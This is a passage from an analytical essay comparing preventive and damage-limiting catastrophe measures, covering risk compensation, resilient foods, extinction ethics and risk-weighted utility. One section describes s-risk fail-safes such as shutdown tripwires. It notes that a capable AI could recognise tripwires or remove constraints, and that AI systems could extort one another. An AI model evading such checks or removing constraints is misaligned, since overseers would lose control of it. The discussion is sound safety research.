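People learn much less from rare disasters. Suppose any incident in the running example would lead people to halve the chance of another. With measure B, the average chance of an incident in the next decade would fall only from 10% to 9.5%, because there is a 90% chance that no incident happens and nobody learns anything. With measure A, the average chance would still be much lower, at about 4.9%.

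Milder incidents might also weaken the will to act. A wealth manager told The Straits Times that the November outages were unlikely to change how most people manage their money. But a US banking regulator asked lenders about the impact, so officials may learn from failures that the public soon forgets.

This is a poor reason to reject measure B. B saves 5.495 million people in the worst incident, so the deadlier disaster would be better in the long run only if the extra reforms it prompted saved more people than that. Eliminating all the risk in the running example would save 10,990 expected lives per decade, so even perfect reforms would take 5,000 years to save that many. A disaster would suggest that the risk was higher than people had thought, but even if it were ten times as high, perfect reforms would still take 500 years. Besides, even with B, the disaster would kill 4.505 million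 people, which would alarm almost everyone. The objection is stronger if a later disaster could be vastly larger than the first.

### Deterring attackers

Strong defences may also deter attackers, because an attacker who expects to achieve little has less reason to attack. Military strategists call this deterrence by denial. If vaccines halve the deaths per attack and attackers make 30% fewer attempts as a result, expected deaths fall by 65%. If the vaccines instead make AI developers careless and attacks rise by 30%, expected deaths fall by only 35%.

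Deterrence works only on attackers who know about the defences and care how much damage their attack does, so it does not prevent accidents. Publicity is also a problem, because a government that advertises its vaccine stockpile to deter terrorists also tells AI developers that their mistakes will do less damage. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends favouring safety work that people believe to be less effective than it is, which is the opposite of what deterrence requires.

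An attacker deterred by one country's vaccines may instead attack a country without them. Levees can similarly push water onto unprotected land. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy, 2022) estimates that levee protection is worth about 2.8% of a home's value, while nearby unprotected homes lose up to 1.1%. About 30% of the levee projects it examined increased flood risk outside the county they protected. A country that deters an attack with its vaccines should therefore get full credit only if the attacker doesn't go on to attack a country without them.

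## What changes if the worst case is extinction or something worse?

The worst incident in the running example kills 10 million people, a little over 0.1% of humanity. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit*, most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars.

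### What are the last 1% worth?

Suppose a network of shelters would save 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, in a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. The shelters would limit the damage without making the disaster less likely. The damage they prevent is the difference between Parfit's two wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone.

Let *N* be the number of people alive now, *V* the value of the future that extinction would destroy (measured in present lives), and *r* the chance that the survivors recover and go on to have an equally good future. The share of the total loss that the shelters prevent is

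$$\frac{0.01N + rV}{N + V}$$

If only present deaths count, *V* is zero and the shelters get 1% credit. If the future counts for almost everything, the credit is close to *r*:

| Value of the future, as a multiple of everyone alive now | *r* = 0.5% | *r* = 5% | *r* = 50% | *r* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.75% | 3% | 25.5% | 45.5% |
| 10 | 0.55% | 4.6% | 45.5% | 81.9% |
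| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 90% |

A preventive measure that halved the chance of the disaster would get 50% credit everywhere in this table. The shelters get more credit than that only if the survivors will probably recover and the future is given a lot of weight. If the chance of recovery is below 1%, counting the future lowers the shelters' credit.

Parfit's ranking means that the shelters' share is more than 50%. On this simple model, that is true only if the survivors have a better than even chance of recovering, however valuable the future is. Rendall mentions an estimate that losing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than losing 99%, which requires even more confidence in recovery. If the survivors have even a 1% chance of never recovering, extinction can be at most about 100 times as bad as the war that kills 99%.

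The main reason for a large *V* is that extinction removes every later generation and everything of value they could have produced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that many moral views therefore treat extinction as far worse than the deaths alone. McMahan (1986) applied this to nuclear deterrence, arguing that asking only whether Americans would be "better red or dead" ignores people in other countries and, perhaps more importantly, the effects of nuclear war on future generations.

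The usual reason for setting *V* at zero is that people who never exist can't be made worse off. Someone who thinks this can still consider the deaths of 8 billion people an enormous loss, but they won't think that saving the last 80 million matters more than saving any other 80 million.

Antinatalists go further and make *V* negative. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, says they hold that extinction is better than survival, even if the additional people would be happy and make nobody else worse off. An antinatalist would count the shelters' ability to save the future as a disadvantage.

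Many people fall between these positions, and where they fall can depend on their discount rate. This rate shrinks the value of a benefit for every year it is delayed. Suppose everyone alive now would live another 40 years and then be replaced by a population of the same size that continues forever. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the later people together count for about 0.4 times as much as the people alive now. At 1% they count for about twice as much, and at 0.1% about 25 times as much.

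### Would the survivors recover?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that a few survivors might be able to rebuild even after a disaster that killed most of humanity. But Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, point out that earlier generations have used up the most accessible fossil fuels and minerals, and that the climate may not be as stable as it has been for the last 10,000 years. People might also permanently lose trust in each other. If civilisation took long enough to recover, a natural disaster could kill the survivors first.

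Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other permanent losses: a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even if people lived comfortably. Avoiding extinction doesn't guarantee avoiding either of these. This matters for AI because whatever killed 99% of people might still be in control afterwards. The shelters would save 80 million lives, but the survivors might have almost no chance of regaining control of their future.

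A recovered civilisation could also be worse than the one it replaced. Denkenberger and colleagues worry that a catastrophe could make global totalitarianism more likely, or leave people with worse values that advanced AI then makes permanent. If the chance of recovery is 60% but the recovered future is half as good, the shelters preserve 30% of the future's value.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* objects more generally that preventing extinction makes worthless futures less likely but might replace them with futures that are only slightly better. This objection seems especially strong for the shelters, because a world with 1% of its population left is close to an empty one, whereas preventing the disaster would leave a working civilisation.

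### Comparing resilient foods with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues have tried to quantify this sort of choice. They compare research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any human task, with research on resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight. These foods include mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

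Resilient foods are mainly for a nuclear war whose smoke blocks the sun for years. The world stores about half a year's food. By one estimate, about 90% of the people who survived the war would starve if the sun were blocked for five years. Resilient foods could feed the survivors, though they wouldn't prevent deaths from the bombs.

The model draws 32,000 sets of inputs from ranges of plausible values and calculates how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar saves. In one version, many of the inputs come from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, chose the inputs for the other. These are the averages for nuclear war:

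| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that the preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of the preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives a rough idea of the benefit, which is 1.5% of humanity's potential in the survey version and 0.5% in Sandberg's. The full model also includes smaller food shortages.

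For AGI safety, the model assumes about 500 researchers, each costing $6 million over a career. Doubling all their work would cost another $3 billion and prevent only about 3% of AI catastrophes. Much of the result comes from the contrast with nuclear war, where less than $100 million prevents 20% to 30% of the long-term loss.

The survey version of the model gave 84% confidence that even the 100-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods was more cost-effective than a dollar spent on AGI safety, and Sandberg's version gave 93%. For the next dollar at the time, when almost nobody had spent anything on resilient foods, the figures were 98% and 99%. The result reversed only when Denkenberger and colleagues made three to five of the most important inputs pessimistic at once. But they warn that the model can't capture much of the uncertainty about the far future.

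The paper also estimates the moral hazard from a backup food supply, which might make governments less careful about nuclear war. Studies of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a war roughly tenfold. During the rest of the Cold War, nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20%, which might have reduced the potential damage by 10%. If governments respond that weakly to a tenfold change, a food plan would lose only about 1% of its benefit. The survey version uses a more cautious 4%.

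Only eight of the 32 researchers answered the survey. Two of them had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with ALLFED, which ran the survey and works on resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the foods look better.

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, asked three people to assess the paper. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, praised the paper's potential importance but thought it would be "premature to reallocate funding" from AI risk based on it alone. Bates' main objection was that the paper never compares resilient foods with doing nothing, so a mediocre case for the foods could look excellent next to a very poor case for AI safety.

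The full evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* are on the review site Sciety. Bates also criticises the lack of a discount rate and calls it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the impact of a nuclear war between the US and a similarly powerful country. The estimate seems to assume that distribution networks would survive the war. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the cost was probably too low and that they had since raised it. They added that they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to divert it from AGI safety.

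The comparison is between limiting the damage from one danger and preventing another, so it doesn't show that limiting the damage from an AI catastrophe is better than preventing one. Resilient foods could help if an AI-related disaster disrupted farming, and ALLFED has called for societal resilience as one layer of defence against AI. But in the model, an AGI catastrophe means extinction or an equally permanent loss, so resilient foods get no credit for reducing its damage. The model also spreads existential risk over a century, and if AGI arrives much sooner, plans for a nuclear winter will have less time to be useful.

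### Making failure less terrible

Some futures could be worse than extinction. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) use "suffering risks", or s-risks, for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A measure that made such an outcome less bad might save no lives, and it would get no credit under a formula like *p* = *c* × *g* × *e* that covers only extinction.

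*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) argues for "fail-safe" measures that make an AI failure less terrible without making it less likely. Gloor worries that a very powerful AI could cause suffering as a side effect. It might run huge numbers of worker programs, or detailed simulations of evolution, and some of these might be able to suffer. An AI with no goal of avoiding suffering would have no reason to stop.

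Gloor is also worried about near misses, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI good goals. If they program it to create as many happy people as possible but define "happy" wrongly, it could fill the universe with miserable people. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to create people for their own sake.

One of Gloor's proposals is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the AI's main goal, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. Another is to test early systems with harmless "dummy" goals, so that a system that unexpectedly became very powerful would do less damage.

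In Gloor's account, an AI with a modest goal could cause more suffering than one with an ambitious goal. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would spend most of its resources on paperclips, while one whose goal was only to protect a single paperclip would have far more left for research and simulations, where Gloor expects most of the suffering to occur.

Tobias Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses the term for any technical work that makes AI less likely to cause s-risks, including work on systems that do what their developers want. One aim is to stop conflicts between AI systems from escalating, for example when one system tries to extort another by threatening to cause suffering.

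Baumann gives more concrete suggestions in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. Developers could set up a tripwire, a tempting but forbidden opportunity that triggers a shutdown if the AI takes it. They could also use one AI system to search for situations in which another would cause vast suffering, then retrain the second on those situations.

Gloor and Baumann both think this work may be easier than full alignment, which means getting an AI to reliably pursue human values. Avoiding a few terrible outcomes is less ambitious than achieving one very good outcome, and few people work on the problem. But Baumann admits that the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about how a powerful AI will behave, in which case avoiding the worst outcomes might be nearly as hard as alignment.

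The individual proposals have problems too. An AI might remove a constraint that gets in the way of its goals, and a sufficiently intelligent one would probably recognise a tripwire. Baumann accepts that many, if not all, of the suggestions may be infeasible. In a comment on Baumann's introduction, Gloor later described most of the 2016 proposals as "inapplicable" and too clumsy compared with the best alignment approaches, and recommended research on bargaining and threats instead. This criticism seriously weakens the case for the specific measures, but not the idea that some failures are much worse than others.

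How much credit a fail-safe measure deserves also depends on values. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people lose control of a powerful AI, and 5% of those failures lead to vast suffering while the rest lead to extinction. Alignment work would cut the chance of failure from 10% to 9%, and a fail-safe measure would cut the share of failures that lead to vast suffering from 5% to 2.5%. The table sets extinction at zero:

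| Value of a good future | Value of vast suffering | Gain from alignment work | Gain from the fail-safe measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | −100 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 | −1,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | −1,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If a good future is worth 100, the fail-safe measure scores higher only when vast suffering is worth less than −500. Gloor argues that people with almost any values could at least accept fail-safe measures. That may be right, but people can accept a measure and still think the money would do more good elsewhere.

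Gloor and Baumann disagree about whether alignment work could make the worst outcomes more likely. In the comments, Gloor argues that the worst failures come from alignment efforts that partly succeed, so they wouldn't occur if nobody tried to align AI. Baumann replies that a completely misaligned AI is dangerous too and might come into conflict with other AI systems. If Gloor is right, an assessor should check whether a preventive measure makes the remaining failures worse.

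### If extinction is infinitely bad

Some people consider extinction so bad that no finite number could represent the loss. On that view, safety measures can't be compared by expected loss, because any chance of extinction, whether 1% or one in a billion, makes the expected loss infinite. Halving the chance doesn't lower the expected loss, and neither does a damage-limiting measure that prevents extinction 99.9% of the time, because a 0.1% chance of failure remains.

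With heavy-tailed losses, an expected loss can be infinite even though every possible loss is finite. Here a single outcome is enough.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise this problem for AI safety cases. If releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in its risk assessment would seem to be infinite.

The simplest solution is to put a limit on how bad extinction can be. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that humanity's future has a finite maximum value. Rendall reports that in 2004 Richard Posner put the cost of extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth $600 million, and assessors could compare it with other measures as usual.

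A limit can still be so high that extinction outweighs everything else. If extinction is as bad as 10 quadrillion deaths, lowering its probability by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives. Measure B saves 5,495 expected lives, so an error of one in a billion in the estimated chance of extinction would matter far more than measure B, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

Assessors could also avoid multiplying by infinity by preferring whichever measure leaves the lowest chance of extinction and counting other deaths only to break ties. This rule would give credit for halving the chance of extinction, but it would also rank a one-in-a-trillion reduction above saving millions of people from a smaller disaster.

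Feakins and colleagues suggest using a rule from British safety regulation. The owner of a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this rule, a developer could release a model that still carried some risk.

The rule works for both preventive and damage-limiting measures, but it doesn't solve the problem of infinite severity. If extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost is disproportionate. Someone has to put a finite value on the benefit before applying the rule. With Posner's figure, a regulator who allowed costs of up to ten times the benefit would expect a developer to spend up to $6 billion to cut the chance of extinction by one in a million.

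### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets people take the worst outcomes especially seriously without treating any of them as infinitely bad. It changes the weight given to probabilities instead of the value given to outcomes, which is how it differs from the harm scales used for catastrophe aversion. With outcomes ordered from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₙ, the score is

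$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} w\big(P(u \ge u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *w* of the chance of doing at least that well. If *w*(*p*) = *p*, the score is ordinary expected utility. If *w*(*p*) = *p*², improvements that aren't certain count for less, so the worst outcomes matter more.

Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* compares two bird reserves. One is certain to gain 10 new species, while the other has a 60% chance of gaining 20 and a 40% chance of gaining none. The second has the higher average, 12 species. But if *w*(*p*) = *p*², it scores 0.36 × 20 = 7.2, so the certain 10 species are better. Many people would also choose the first reserve, and that doesn't seem unreasonable.

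The rule gives almost the same loss for measures A and B. If *w*(*p*) = *p*² and every death is equally bad, the loss is 21,950 with no measure, 10,983 with measure A and 10,966 with measure B. A and B stay close because every incident in the running example is fairly unlikely, and squaring roughly doubles the weight of all unlikely losses.

Risk aversion makes much more difference when good and bad futures are both reasonably likely. Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, applies it to longtermism, the view that people should devote much of their resources to making a long and happy future more likely. Most efforts to do this also make a long and miserable future more likely, though by a smaller amount. This can be a problem for someone averse to risk, though not for someone who maximises expected utility.

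Suppose a happy future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a miserable future −1. A measure cuts the chance of extinction from 50% to 40%, and 60% of the futures in which people survive are happy:

| | Extinction | Happy future | Miserable future | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| Less extinction | 40% | 36% | 24% | 0.12 | −0.29 |
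| Certain extinction | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Expected utility favours preventing extinction, but certain extinction gets the highest risk-weighted score when *w*(*p*) = *p*². The effect of a small change in the chance of extinction depends on the starting point. Cutting it from 10% to 9% would slightly improve the risk-weighted score, although certain extinction would still score higher than either.

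Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule, but doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew predicts that many people will see the result as a reason to reject longtermist values or the idea that only consequences matter. Pettigrew takes no position on which conclusion to draw.

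Part of the dispute is about whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak thinks people should avoid risk by default when they choose for others. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects that this default is hard to apply to the distant future, because present choices affect who will exist. No known method combines different people's interests in such cases while respecting their attitudes to risk. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew, adds that present choices can also affect future people's attitudes to risk.

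The same reply points out that even a very risk-averse person needn't try to hasten extinction, since reducing the dangers that humanity will face might be better. Suppose a fail-safe measure turned half of the miserable futures in the table into extinction. The chances would then be 60% extinction, 30% happy and 10% miserable, and the risk-weighted score would rise from −0.27 to −0.10. A preventive measure that made those futures happy instead would raise it to −0.03.
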